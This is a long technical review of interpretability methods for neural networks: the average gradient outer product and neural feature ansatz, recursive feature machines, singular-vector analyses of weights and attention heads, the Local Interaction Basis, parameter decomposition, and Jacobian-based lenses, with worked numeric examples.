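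Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) point out in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that for any unit vector z, zᵀGz is the average squared rate at which the output changes along z. The top eigenvector of G is therefore the direction in which small changes affect the output most, averaged over the data.

Take a function that depends only on the sum of its two inputs, f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)². Its gradient is (6, 6) at the input (1, 2) and (0, 0) at the input (1, −1). Averaging the two outer products gives

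G = [[18, 18], [18, 18]]

The eigenvalue is 36 along (1, 1)/√2 and 0 along (1, −1)/√2. The second is 0 because raising one input and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. Any other function of x₁ + x₂ would give the same eigenvectors, as long as its gradient isn't zero on every example. So G shows which combination of inputs matters, but not how the output depends on it.

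The output's response to small input changes can also be misleading. Tansley and colleagues give a family of examples that includes f(x) = 0.1 cos(100x₁) + x₂. The output always stays within 0.1 of x₂, but the cosine is so steep that, with x₁ spread evenly between −π and π, the average squared derivative is 50 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The top eigenvector therefore points along x₁, even though large changes in x₁ barely affect the output.

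### The neural feature ansatz

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that training makes a layer's weights reflect this matrix. Their neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess about the form of an answer) states that for a layer with weight matrix W,

WᵀW ∝ G

where G uses gradients with respect to that layer's input. Other versions raise G to a power. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) uses the square root, and Tansley and colleagues prove that the right power is 1/L for a network of L linear layers, if adjacent layers start out suitably balanced. The power changes the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors, so it doesn't affect which directions count as features.

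The eigenvectors of WᵀW are the right singular vectors of W. Under the ansatz, they are also the eigenvectors of G, so the directions that the layer amplifies most are those to which the output is most sensitive. For example, a neuron that adds its two inputs and squares the total, giving (x₁ + x₂)², has weights W = (1, 1). Then WᵀW = [[1, 1], [1, 1]], which is G divided by 18.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks. The median correlation between the entries of the two matrices was above 0.85. For four tasks with celebrity photographs, the correlation in the first layer was above 0.97. To limit the influence of the random starting weights, they started the first layer near zero and, in the tabular tests, subtracted the starting weights before computing WᵀW.

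High correlations don't guarantee that the eigenvectors match. Tansley and colleagues consider the function ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with inputs spread equally over the four combinations of signs. A network can compute it with one neuron for each input, so WᵀW is the identity matrix. But

G = [[0.5, 0.25], [0.25, 0.5]]

and no power of G is proportional to the identity. The top eigenvector of G is the sum of the inputs, which neither neuron computes. Even so, the cosine similarity between the two matrices is 0.89, and with the square root of G it is 0.97. High scores are easier to get with such small matrices, but the example shows that a score near 1 can hide a disagreement about what the features are.

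The same example satisfies the ansatz if we add a third neuron with weights (1, 1) and an output weight of zero. This neuron has no effect on the output, but it changes WᵀW to [[2, 1], [1, 2]], which is exactly proportional to G.

### Why the weights and gradients align

Part of the agreement is built in. A layer first computes the totals Wx, called pre-activations, and then applies a function such as ReLU. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to x is Wᵀ times the gradient with respect to the pre-activations. It follows that

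G = WᵀKW

where K is the average gradient outer product for the pre-activations. Since W appears on both sides of the ansatz, the ansatz holds automatically if K is a multiple of the identity. In the example with one neuron, K is a single number, so the ansatz would have held for any weights, trained or not.

Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, tested how much of the agreement this explains. They trained a network on a sum of products of neighbouring inputs, x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ and so on around a ring of five, with extra inputs that had no effect. K was far from the identity, but the similarity between WᵀW and G was still 0.93. When they replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, the similarity fell to 0.53. The rest of the agreement therefore depended on how W and K lined up.

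They explain this with a tangent kernel that compares two inputs by their gradients with respect to the pre-activations, whereas the NTK uses gradients with respect to the parameters. In one step of gradient descent, each example changes W by a multiple of gxᵀ, where g is its pre-activation gradient and x is its input to the layer. The outer products of these gradients g make up K, so training tends to align the left singular vectors of W with the eigenvectors of K. In line with this explanation, the match was consistently better for the weight changes than for the weights themselves, which still contained their random starting values.

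The alignment can fail badly when the data are unbalanced. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, trained a network to compute

0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄

on data where all but about one input in 100,000 was (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input the gradient is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so G is almost entirely about x₁ and x₂. But the network also had to fit the rare inputs, and x₃x₄ needs larger weights because its coefficient is 50 times as large. The similarity between WᵀW and G was below 0.068. A feature that matters only in rare situations can thus take up most of a layer's weights and barely appear in the average gradients.

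Boix-Adsera and colleagues also derived an alternative to the ansatz. If training includes a penalty of strength λ on large weights and has fully converged, then

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σ ∇ℓᵢ xᵢᵀ

where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the layer's input xᵢ. This follows from setting the derivative of the total loss to zero and multiplying by Wᵀ. In the unbalanced task, its two sides had a similarity of 0.994. However, the relation is a poor guide to a network that is still learning, because the two sides match closely only near the end of training.

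### Glasses, lipstick and stars

In the first layer of an image model, each row of G corresponds to a pixel (or one of its colour values), so one can display the diagonal of G as a picture. Small changes to the bright pixels affect the output most. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did this with WᵀW for a network trained to recognise glasses, and the bright pixels formed the shape of a pair of glasses.

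For a network trained to recognise lipstick, the bright pixels were around the eyes. To check that the network was using the eyes, the researchers replaced the lips in every test photograph with those of one person, and accuracy, initially 91%, fell by only 3.7%. When they replaced the eyes instead, it fell by 27%, to slightly above chance. In another test, they added a small star to the corner of pictures of trucks and planes, gold for trucks and black for planes. The network relied on the star instead of the vehicles.

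People can recognise all three patterns, but only the glasses match the concept the labels describe. The evidence for the lipstick example is stronger than for the others, which rely on pictures alone, because the researchers changed the photographs and measured the effect.

The pictures show only the diagonal of G, which is the same whether a function depends on the sum of two pixels or on their difference, provided the derivatives are the same size. They can therefore show that a network's output depends on the pixels around the eyes, but not which pattern in those pixels affects the output.

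### Recursive feature machines

Nothing in the definition of G requires a neural network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used this to build the recursive feature machine, which adds feature learning to kernel regression. The algorithm starts with a kernel such as

k(x, z) = exp(−γ√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)))

where γ is a positive constant and M is initially the identity matrix, so that similarity depends on ordinary distance. It then repeats three steps:

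1. Fit the training data by kernel regression.
2. Compute G for the fitted function.
3. Replace M with G, or a power of it, and start again.

If the correct answer depends only on x₁ + x₂, M should come to resemble [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. The distance between (1, 2) and (3, 0) would then be zero, because M maps their difference, (−2, 2), to zero. The algorithm would give the same answer for both points after learning it for one of them.

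This can work even when the first fit isn't good. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that, for a class of functions that depend on only a few directions, G can recover those directions even when the first fit captures mainly the simplest part of the function. The next round then amplifies those directions relative to the others.

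Recursive feature machines often learn the same features as neural networks. On 12 tasks with celebrity photographs, the top eigenvector of M correlated above 0.99 with the top eigenvector of WᵀW in a network's first layer. Since these machines have no neurons, this suggests that the first-layer feature depends largely on the task and the data, and would appear in many different models.

Modular addition gives a more mixed picture. As Boix-Adsera and colleagues recount, *Emergence in non-neural models* found that recursive feature machines also grok it, and that the learned matrices are made of circulant blocks, in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place. Every circulant matrix has waves as eigenvectors, so waves appear here too. But random circulant matrices seem to be enough for the method to work on new sums. When Boix-Adsera and colleagues ran the algorithm with G and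 with their own alternative, both versions reached 100% accuracy on sums modulo 61, using features that had the same general form but differed in their particulars.

Averaging over all the data can also merge features that apply in different situations. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *xRFM*, give the example of a function that depends on x₁, x₃ and x₅ when x₀ is positive, and on x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₃ otherwise. An ordinary recursive feature machine identifies all seven inputs as relevant. xRFM splits the data along the top eigenvector of G, which here separates positive from negative x₀, and learns separate features for each part.

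### Directions for concepts named in advance

Researchers have also used recursive feature machines to monitor AI models, with state-of-the-art results according to Boix-Adsera and colleagues. The algorithm can search for a concept chosen in advance. To look for sarcasm in a language model, for example, one could label texts as sarcastic or sincere, record the model's activations on each text, and train a recursive feature machine to predict the labels from the activations. The top eigenvector of G is then a candidate direction for sarcasm.

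In the ansatz, G contains gradients of the network's own output, but in this procedure it contains gradients of a separate predictor that researchers trained on human labels. If the predictor works on new texts, the activations contain information about sarcasm, or about something that goes along with it, as eye make-up presumably goes along with lipstick. If adding the direction to the activations makes the model's replies more sarcastic, the direction also affects behaviour. But the search began with the concept, so neither result shows that the network's own components, such as its neurons or singular vectors, match human concepts, and every component could still mix sarcasm with a dozen other things.

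In the earlier example of red and blue eggs and cubes, h = c·a + s·b, and no direction in the layer tracks the product c·s, which separates red cubes and blue eggs from the other two objects. But a predictor trained to recognise that category can get every label right by multiplying a·h by b·h. Its gradient is s·a + c·b, and if the four objects are equally common, G has the same eigenvalue for a and b. The procedure therefore detects the category perfectly, but G identifies only the plane that contains colour and shape.

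## Features from the singular vectors of a single layer

The Jacobian of a linear map is the map's matrix. If y = Wx, the derivative of yᵢ with respect to xⱼ is the weight Wᵢⱼ, whatever the input. Most Jacobians in a network change with the input, but a weight matrix doesn't, so researchers can compute its singular vectors without any data.

The SVD writes the layer's output as a sum:

Wx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

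For each right singular vector vᵢ, the layer measures how far the input extends along vᵢ, multiplies by the gain σᵢ, and adds that multiple of the left singular vector uᵢ to its output. In the two-neuron network from earlier, the first layer has the weights [[3, 0], [4, 5]]. On the input (1, 2), the direction with the larger gain contributes (4.5, 13.5) and the other contributes (−1.5, 0.5), which add up to the activations (3, 14).

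The weights show what a layer would do with any input, but not which inputs it receives. A direction with a large gain may rarely occur in the data, or later layers may not use the layer's output.

### Turning directions into words and images

A singular vector is a list of numbers, so to interpret it we have to connect it to something recognisable. This is fairly easy in transformers because every layer reads from and adds to one running vector, called the residual stream. At the end of the network, the unembedding turns this vector into a score for each token. If we apply the unembedding directly to a left singular vector, we can see which tokens' scores the layer raises when it adds to the stream in that direction.

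In 2022, researchers looked for features in the singular vectors of GPT-2 models' weight matrices. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head has a query-key matrix, which determines which tokens it attends to, and a value-output matrix, which determines what it copies from them. In one late head of GPT-2 medium, the value-output matrix had separate directions for cold weather, rain and dogs. Another direction had fire words at one end and ice words at the other. When the researchers deleted the fire direction, the model became less likely to answer "fire" to a prompt that called for it. Deleting other directions had a much smaller effect. But deleting a direction from one head was rarely enough to change the model's overall behaviour.

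The direction with the largest gain was often less interpretable than the ones after it, and tended to pick out the most common words. The researchers found the same pattern when they judged 960 directions by hand, 40 from each of the 24 feed-forward layers, but automatic labelling with GPT-3 didn't reproduce it. The strongest effect in a network often applies to almost every input, and the top eigenvectors that Jacot and colleagues and Nam and colleagues found were also nearly constant.

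*The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (Praggastis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) applied the SVD to image models. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and its weights form a four-dimensional block instead of a matrix, so the researchers flattened each filter into one row of a matrix. The first layer of their digit classifier has 32 filters of 3 × 3 weights, which gives a 32 × 9 matrix with nine singular values. To find out what a direction responds to, they adjusted an image until it produced the strongest possible response. Images made this way can have a pattern smeared across them, so the researchers also looked for real images that produced strong responses.

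In the classifier's second layer, the direction with the largest gain responded strongly to all ten digits, so it seems to represent something they share. In the next layer, however, the two directions with the largest gains were associated with recognisable shapes, including an S-curve and a figure eight. Praggastis and colleagues did not start from a list of human concepts, because the network might tell classes apart in a legitimate way that nobody had thought to list.

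### Why an attention head might line up with features

The singular vectors of any matrix are perpendicular, so there is no obvious reason for them to match a network's features. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, investigated when and why they do.

They studied the query-key matrix, Ω. If r is the vector for the current token and s is the vector for a token it might attend to, the head computes the score

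rᵀΩs = σ₁(r·u₁)(v₁·s) + σ₂(r·u₂)(v₂·s) + …

Here both sets of singular vectors read from tokens, the uᵢ from the current token and the vᵢ from the other one. A term is large only if each token contains the feature that its vector detects. For example, u₁ might detect a verb that needs an object, and v₁ might detect a person's name. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares of attention.

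The researchers added an attention head to Elhage and colleagues' toy model. They trained the head to attend from the current token to another token when the current token contained a chosen feature and the other token contained that feature's partner. The feature directions and the head's weights developed together, so the researchers could compare them.

Without the head, 20 features in ten dimensions formed ten pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When the head had to detect one pair of features, its matrix developed a single large singular value, and the corresponding singular vectors pointed along those two features. The two features also became perpendicular to all the others, which moved into the remaining eight dimensions. In a larger model, with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to detect, all 40 relevant features lined up with singular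 vectors.

Franco and colleagues proved three theorems that help explain this. The simplest case has fixed features and a head that needs to detect only one pair, x₁ in the current token and y₁ in the other. After training, Ω has one nonzero singular value, and its left singular vector satisfies

u₁ ∝ (XXᵀ)⁻¹x₁

where the columns of X are all the features that can occur in the current token. The same formula gives v₁ from y₁. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, XXᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix and u₁ points exactly along x₁. This can happen even in superposition, for instance with three features in a plane at 120 degrees to one another.

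If the features are spread unevenly, the singular vector can point in a different direction from the feature. For example, with two features x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the formula gives u₁ = (0.8, −0.6), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with x₁. But u₁ is perpendicular to x₂, so the head can detect x₁ without interference from x₂. The direction that best detects a feature is therefore not always the direction in which the network stores it.

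The proof assumes part of its conclusion. With more features than dimensions, generally no matrix gives a score of 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. The theorem therefore assumes that the head is trained to imitate the best linear approximation to this rule, whose formula already contains the singular vectors. The theorem then shows that this training has no other solution.

The next theorem covers features that are spread almost evenly. If the features in both tokens are equally uneven, it guarantees nothing once a measure of the unevenness exceeds about 0.11. Franco and colleagues estimated this measure for GPT-2, using the directions in a sparse autoencoder as stand-ins for features, and got values between 10 and 55, so the theorem doesn't cover GPT-2. But when they stretched the features in the toy model to a similar degree, the average cosine similarity between features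 and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. The relevant features were perpendicular before the stretching, which may have kept the similarity high.

The last theorem explains why the features become perpendicular. If the head has already aligned with one pair, and the network is penalised for interference between features, the next pair will become perpendicular to the first as long as this doesn't make the attention less accurate. Something similar happened during training. The top left singular vector settled on its feature around step 1,500. Around step 4,000 the next singular vector settled too, and its feature then shifted abruptly.

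Alignment persisted across large changes in the settings, but not when features were very rare. By default, each feature was present in 52% of tokens. Below about 4%, the pairs occurred too rarely for the head to learn them. Many features of real text must be rarer than that, although language models also train on far more data.

A head can also have fewer dimensions than pairs to detect. Franco and colleagues gave a five-dimensional head up to ten pairs to detect. The most important pairs kept their own singular vectors, while the least important all shared the last vector. The head could then fail to distinguish half of one pair from half of another.

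### Sparse attention in real models

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment instead. If the singular vectors match features and only a few relevant features are present, only a few terms in the sum for rᵀΩs should be large. Softmax depends on the differences between scores, so the researchers decomposed each token's score minus the average score of the other tokens.

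The researchers used sentences like "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary", and looked at attention heads that earlier work had linked to this task. In Pythia-160M, a small language model with many saved checkpoints, the decomposition became sparser as training went on. When the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values, the sparsity disappeared, so it depends on the particular directions and isn't just due to a few large singular values. The largest terms often came from some of the smallest singular values, so a researcher who examined only the directions with the largest singular values would have missed them.

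For most of these heads, one to four terms were enough to reach the total. This count can make a decomposition look sparser than it is, because positive and negative terms cancel. If the terms are 5, 4, −4 and −4, the total is 1, so the first term is enough to reach it even though all four are large. Franco and colleagues also used a measure based on the absolute sizes of the terms, which avoids this problem, and found the same trend.

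Alignment predicts sparsity, but sparsity could have other causes. A singular vector might point along a mixture of several features that usually occur together. Franco and colleagues also mention that some singular vectors may follow a direction that many features share. Because the test doesn't involve human concepts, it can show that a few directions determine where a head attends, but not what those directions represent.

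### Labelling the attention heads of CLIP

CLIP is a model that maps images and texts into a shared space, where a photograph of a dog lies close to the words "a dog". This makes it possible to label an internal direction with phrases. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, decomposed the value-output matrices in the last four layers of a CLIP image model. With 16 heads per layer and 64 singular vectors per head, this gave 4,096 directions in which the heads write. (The paper treats activations as rows, so there the right singular vectors write and the left ones read.)

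For each direction, they searched a large database of everyday concepts for a few phrases whose weighted sum came close to it. The phrases for one direction were "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". Those for another were "two girls", "doublepack" and "comedy duos", which a person might sum up as "two of something". Each direction had the largest gain in its head, so the top direction isn't always hard to interpret.

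The lists of phrases are coherent partly because the algorithm favors phrases similar to those it has already chosen. It also describes every direction in human terms, whether or not such a description fits. Even 50 phrases did not fully reconstruct some directions. But when Gentile and colleagues replaced the last layer's directions with the reconstructions, the model classified images almost as accurately as before, so what the phrases left out mattered little for that task.

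Editing the model gives a better test of the labels. On the Waterbirds images, CLIP often relies on the background instead of the bird. Gentile and colleagues asked a language model to pick the directions whose phrases were about backgrounds or locations, and they then set the gains of those directions to zero.

| Change to CLIP | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
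| Remove random directions | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Remove whole heads linked to backgrounds | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Remove background directions | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Removing the same number of random directions made the model slightly worse, so the phrases are at least somewhat informative about what the directions do. Removing individual directions was only a little better than removing whole heads.

Other edits had smaller effects. Gentile and colleagues tried to make CLIP return safe captions for violent, sexual or otherwise unsafe images. The correct safe caption was among the top ten results 38.9% of the time before the edit and 40.4% afterwards. For a CLIP model trained specifically for this task, the figure was 62.3%. Rescaling directions to suit a particular classification task improved accuracy by at most one percentage point on three datasets.

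### The Local Interaction Basis

None of these methods takes account of both the data a layer receives and what the next layer does with its activations. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, proposed a method that does. It carries out the plan, which Bushnaq had mentioned in 2022, of finding features one layer at a time. The method starts at the last layer, where it uses ordinary principal components, and works backwards. At each earlier layer it takes four steps:

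1. Record the activations on a dataset, subtract their average and find the principal components. Drop any direction in which the activations barely vary.
2. Whiten the activations, which means rescaling the remaining directions so that each has a variance of 1.
3. For every input, compute the Jacobian of the next layer's features with respect to the whitened directions. Stack the Jacobians for all the inputs into one tall matrix and take its right singular vectors. Drop those with singular values near zero, because moving along them has almost no effect on the next layer.
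4. Multiply each remaining feature by its singular value, so that features with more influence on the next layer get larger values.

Whitening makes the activations vary equally in every direction, so the SVD can select axes by their effect on the next layer rather than by how much the data vary along them.

The two-neuron network shows how stacking works, if we leave out the whitening. Its layer-to-layer Jacobian is [[3, 0], [4, 5]] at the input (1, 2) and [[3, 0], [0, 0]] at (1, −1). Stacking them gives a matrix with four rows, for which

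JᵀJ = [[34, 20], [20, 25]]

The eigenvalues are 50 and 9, and the top right singular vector is (5, 4)/√41. This lies between the directions that each input would give on its own, which are (1, 1)/√2 for the first and (1, 0) for the second. Apart from the whitening, this step finds the eigenvectors of the average gradient outer product, with the next layer's features in place of the network's output.

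Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues compared the method with principal components on three kinds of network. The first was a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, which they trained five times from different starting weights. In each network they took the top ten features from each of three layers and counted how many were at least 90% explained by a single wave.

| Network | Local Interaction Basis | Principal components |
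|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 2 | 13 | 13 |
| 3 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 13 | 5 |

The Local Interaction Basis was clearly ahead in only one network, but it was better at leaving out features that had no effect on the output. In the middle layer, it included three such features across the five networks, compared with about 14 for the principal components.

The results were better for small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which contains six classes of animals and four of vehicles. In each layer, the method found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles, whereas the principal components spread this distinction over several directions. In the final layer, that direction had an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the whole network.

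The label "animal or vehicle" explained only 54% of the variance along this direction, so the rest could have been noise or a second function. To test this, the researchers replaced each input's value along the direction with the average for animals or for vehicles, whichever was correct. Accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some improvement was likely, since the replacement gives the network part of the answer. But if the remaining variance had been important to the network, removing it should have lowered accuracy.

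The method mostly failed on language models. In the sixth block of GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text. One marked the first token, another rose steadily with position, and the other two rose and fell in waves as position increased. Most other directions were hard to interpret, and the principal components were no harder. One direction responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but neither pattern explained its moderate responses.

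Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues had also hoped that the new features would interact sparsely, with each one affecting only a few in the next layer. In GPT-2 small they could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions while raising the loss by less than 0.1, but they could remove nearly as many when they used principal components as the features instead.

### More features than dimensions

The researchers suspected that one of their assumptions was wrong for language models. Like any SVD, their method finds at most one feature per dimension, so it can find at most 768 in GPT-2 small's residual stream. If the model stores thousands of features there in superposition, the method must miss most of them or mix them together. Whitening allows features to be at angles other than 90 degrees in the original activations, but it doesn't raise this limit.

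This objection is weaker for attention heads, because the limit applies to each matrix separately. CLIP's residual stream has 1,024 dimensions, but Gentile and colleagues obtained 4,096 directions from four layers by decomposing each head on its own. Franco and colleagues' toy model also suggests that when a head needs only a few features, those features can become perpendicular even while others overlap.

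But a layer can also detect more features than its weight matrix has singular vectors. Suppose a layer has two inputs and three neurons, whose incoming weights point in the three directions, 120 degrees apart, from the earlier example of superposition. After ReLU, an input along any of these directions activates only the matching neuron.

The natural description has three parts, one for each neuron, and each of these inputs needs only one of them, so we could delete the other two without changing the output. The SVD has only two parts. Because its vectors are perpendicular, they can match at most one of the three directions, and inputs along the other directions need both parts.

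### Decomposing the parameters

Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit, and so do transcoders, which learn a sparse replacement for a layer's computation. However, the replacement has a different mathematical form from the original layer, which makes it hard to trace a feature back to the weights. It is therefore hard to know which weights to edit, or how the network will behave on data unlike the dictionary's training data. These problems led some of the researchers behind the Local Interaction Basis to split up the parameters themselves.

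Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They approximated each weight matrix as a sum of pieces. Like a term in the SVD, each piece reads one direction and writes one direction. Unlike SVD terms, the pieces don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. Training adjusts the pieces to meet four requirements:

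- Together, the pieces add up to the original weights.
- The model needs as few of them as possible for any one token.
- Removing any combination of the unneeded pieces, partly or completely, leaves the output almost unchanged.
- Each piece is as simple as possible. The method encourages this by penalising pieces that the model needs often.

The third requirement makes the method count two pieces as needed even if they push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Removing both does no harm, but removing only one does. To enforce this, the training procedure searches for the most damaging combination of removals that the rules allow.

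The method could use up to 38,912 pieces across the model's 24 matrices, but only 9,972 remained in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. The SVD could produce more terms than that, up to 18,432 in total, because each matrix has at most 768 nonzero singular values. Individual matrices may still have used more than 768 pieces. In this model, allowing directions that aren't perpendicular may matter more than allowing more directions.

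All the pieces together reproduced the model well, with a loss of 2.72 compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the pieces that the method classified as necessary for each token, the loss rose to 2.94, so the discarded pieces still contributed something. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

The decomposition also failed when Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues searched extensively for harmful removals. The model's predictions moved 0.83 from the original ones after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. Deleting all the weight matrices moves them about 67. They argue that complete resistance to such a search wouldn't be desirable, but they don't claim to have found the network's exact mechanisms.

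The decomposition reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders trained in the usual way, for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained all the methods on the same objective, though the transcoders did worse on objectives they hadn't been trained for. The researchers report that the decomposition's parts are about as interpretable as transcoder features, and that one part can span several attention heads.

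However, a piece doesn't always have a single meaning. Some seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed strongly along the direction they read and the other when it pointed the opposite way.

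## Features from the Jacobian across many layers

The singular vectors of a layer's weight matrix don't account for what later layers do with that layer's output. Researchers can account for this by taking the Jacobian of the network's final output with respect to a much earlier stage. This Jacobian changes with the input, so they can either analyse a single input exactly or average the Jacobian over many inputs. These two methods lead to very different features.

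### The detached Jacobian

At the input (1, 2), the two-neuron network used earlier has the input-output Jacobian (2, −5). Multiplying the Jacobian by the input gives 2 − 10 = −8, which is exactly the network's output. This works for any ReLU network without constant terms, because the network is linear as long as the same neurons stay on. Language models contain other operations, and their ordinary Jacobian doesn't reproduce their output.

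Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, found a way around this. In many open language models, every operation has the form A(x)·x, where the factor A(x) depends on the input. Some models, for example, use the activation function

Swish(x) = sigmoid(x)·x

where the sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. At x = 1 the sigmoid is 0.731. If we freeze it there, the function becomes 0.731x, which still gives the right output at x = 1. Golden treats the other nonlinear operations in the same way. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size, so Golden freezes the divisor. In attention, Golden freezes the share of attention that each token receives. Everything that remains is linear, and the output is a sum with one matrix for each input token:

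y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + …

Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian. They reproduced the output of models with up to 70 billion parameters, with a relative error of about one part in a million at ordinary precision. A later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, used higher precision on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the error fell below one part in ten trillion.

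Golden then took the SVD of each matrix. Given the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The right singular vectors, which are directions in the input, were mostly closest to the embeddings of words in the text, such as "bridge" and "Marin", though some were closest to words with no clear connection to it. The left singular vectors, which are directions in the output, decoded to possible next words such as "most" and "first". A few singular values were much larger than the rest, and Golden concluded that a few singular vectors are enough to approximate the whole computation.

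The Jacobian can also be computed only up to an intermediate layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which continues the same text with "Golden", the vectors for the early layers decoded to nothing intelligible. In the middle layers, they decoded to words about bridges and then to places around San Francisco, such as Oakland and Berkeley, though many of these middle-layer lists also included scraps of code such as "PushButton".

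### What an exact match shows

The detached Jacobian is exact only for the input that produced it. For Swish, the version frozen at x = 1 predicts an output of 1.46 at x = 2, but the true output is 1.76. The best straight-line approximation near x = 1 is the tangent, which predicts 1.66. Its slope is the true derivative, 0.928, which accounts for the sigmoid also changing with x. Golden acknowledges that the matrices can be extremely different for nearby inputs, but argues that this matters less for language models, because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens, never points in between.

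Another problem is that, even at the original input, many matrices give the same output. Suppose part of a network multiplies two inputs, x₁x₂, and the input is (2, 3). If we hold x₁ fixed, the map is (0, 2). If we hold x₂ fixed, it is (3, 0). Both give the correct output, 6, but their right singular vectors are perpendicular. The derivative, (3, 2), includes both inputs but gives 12 instead of 6 when we multiply it by the input.

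This choice arises in real models such as Llama 3, whose activation function multiplies Swish(Wx) by Zx, where W and Z are weight matrices. Golden freezes the first factor, but freezing Zx and the sigmoid inside Swish instead would give an equally exact match. So we can't use the accuracy of the reconstruction to determine which singular vectors are the model's features.

Freezing attention also removes part of the computation we might want to explain. The detached Jacobian shows what the model copies from each token, given where it attends, but not which properties of the tokens made it attend there. It would miss the features that Franco and colleagues looked for in attention heads if those features affected only the attention scores.

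The words that the left singular vectors decode to are weaker evidence than they seem. If one term of the SVD dominates, the output must point almost exactly along that term's left singular vector or opposite to it. Decoding the vector then mostly recovers the model's prediction, which we already knew. But a large singular value doesn't guarantee that a term dominates. If two terms have singular values of 10 and 3, and the input has components of 0.1 and 1 along their right singular vectors, they contribute 1 and 3 to the output.

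A small steering trial gives some evidence that the matrices capture something that applies beyond the text they were computed for. Golden computed the detached Jacobian for "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer and applied it to the embeddings of other texts. A model that would normally have written about the Grand Canyon instead wrote about hiking "the Bright Golden Gate Bridge" there. But the trial used the entire matrix, so it doesn't show that any one singular vector represents the bridge.

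### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted directions that mean the same thing in every text. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts with the ordinary derivative, without freezing anything. For each layer, the researchers at Anthropic compute

J = average of ∂h′/∂h

where h is the residual stream at that layer and one token position, and h′ is the residual stream at the end of the model, at the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. In practice they often stop one layer before the end, which makes the results slightly cleaner.

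Multiplying J by the unembedding matrix gives one row per token in the vocabulary. The row for "spider" is a direction in the residual stream, and moving the activations along it makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later in the text. To see what an activation vector contains, the researchers multiply it by J, apply the model's usual normalisation and unembedding, and list the highest-scoring tokens.

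An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to intermediate activations, which amounts to assuming that J is the identity matrix. Another, the tuned lens, trains a linear map for each layer to predict the model's final output. The researchers compared both with the Jacobian lens on a question that required the model to work out "Mars" and then its colour. The Jacobian lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" in that order in successive layers. The logit lens gave meaningless fragments until more than halfway through the model. The tuned lens gave "red" from about 38% of the way through and mostly missed the earlier steps. The Jacobian lens was the best of the three at revealing known intermediate steps on all six sets of questions tested, though it was the worst at predicting the next token.

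With singular vectors, researchers find a direction first and then look for a description. In the Jacobian lens, every direction comes with a word or part of a word, so the labels aren't evidence that the model's features match human concepts. That evidence has to come from experiments that test whether the model uses the direction for "spider" as people would use the concept.

### Exchanging one concept for another

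In the main experiments, the researchers measure how far the activations extend along each of two lens directions, swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the activations unchanged. Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 8. When they swapped the amounts for "spider" and "ant", the model answered 6, although neither word appeared in the text or the answer.

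They repeated this on 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step. The exchange produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the intermediate concept worked best in earlier layers than those where exchanging the answer worked best. This suggests that the model used the concept to work out the answer, and that the exchange did not just replace the answer directly, as it could have if the "spider" direction contained some of the answer "8".

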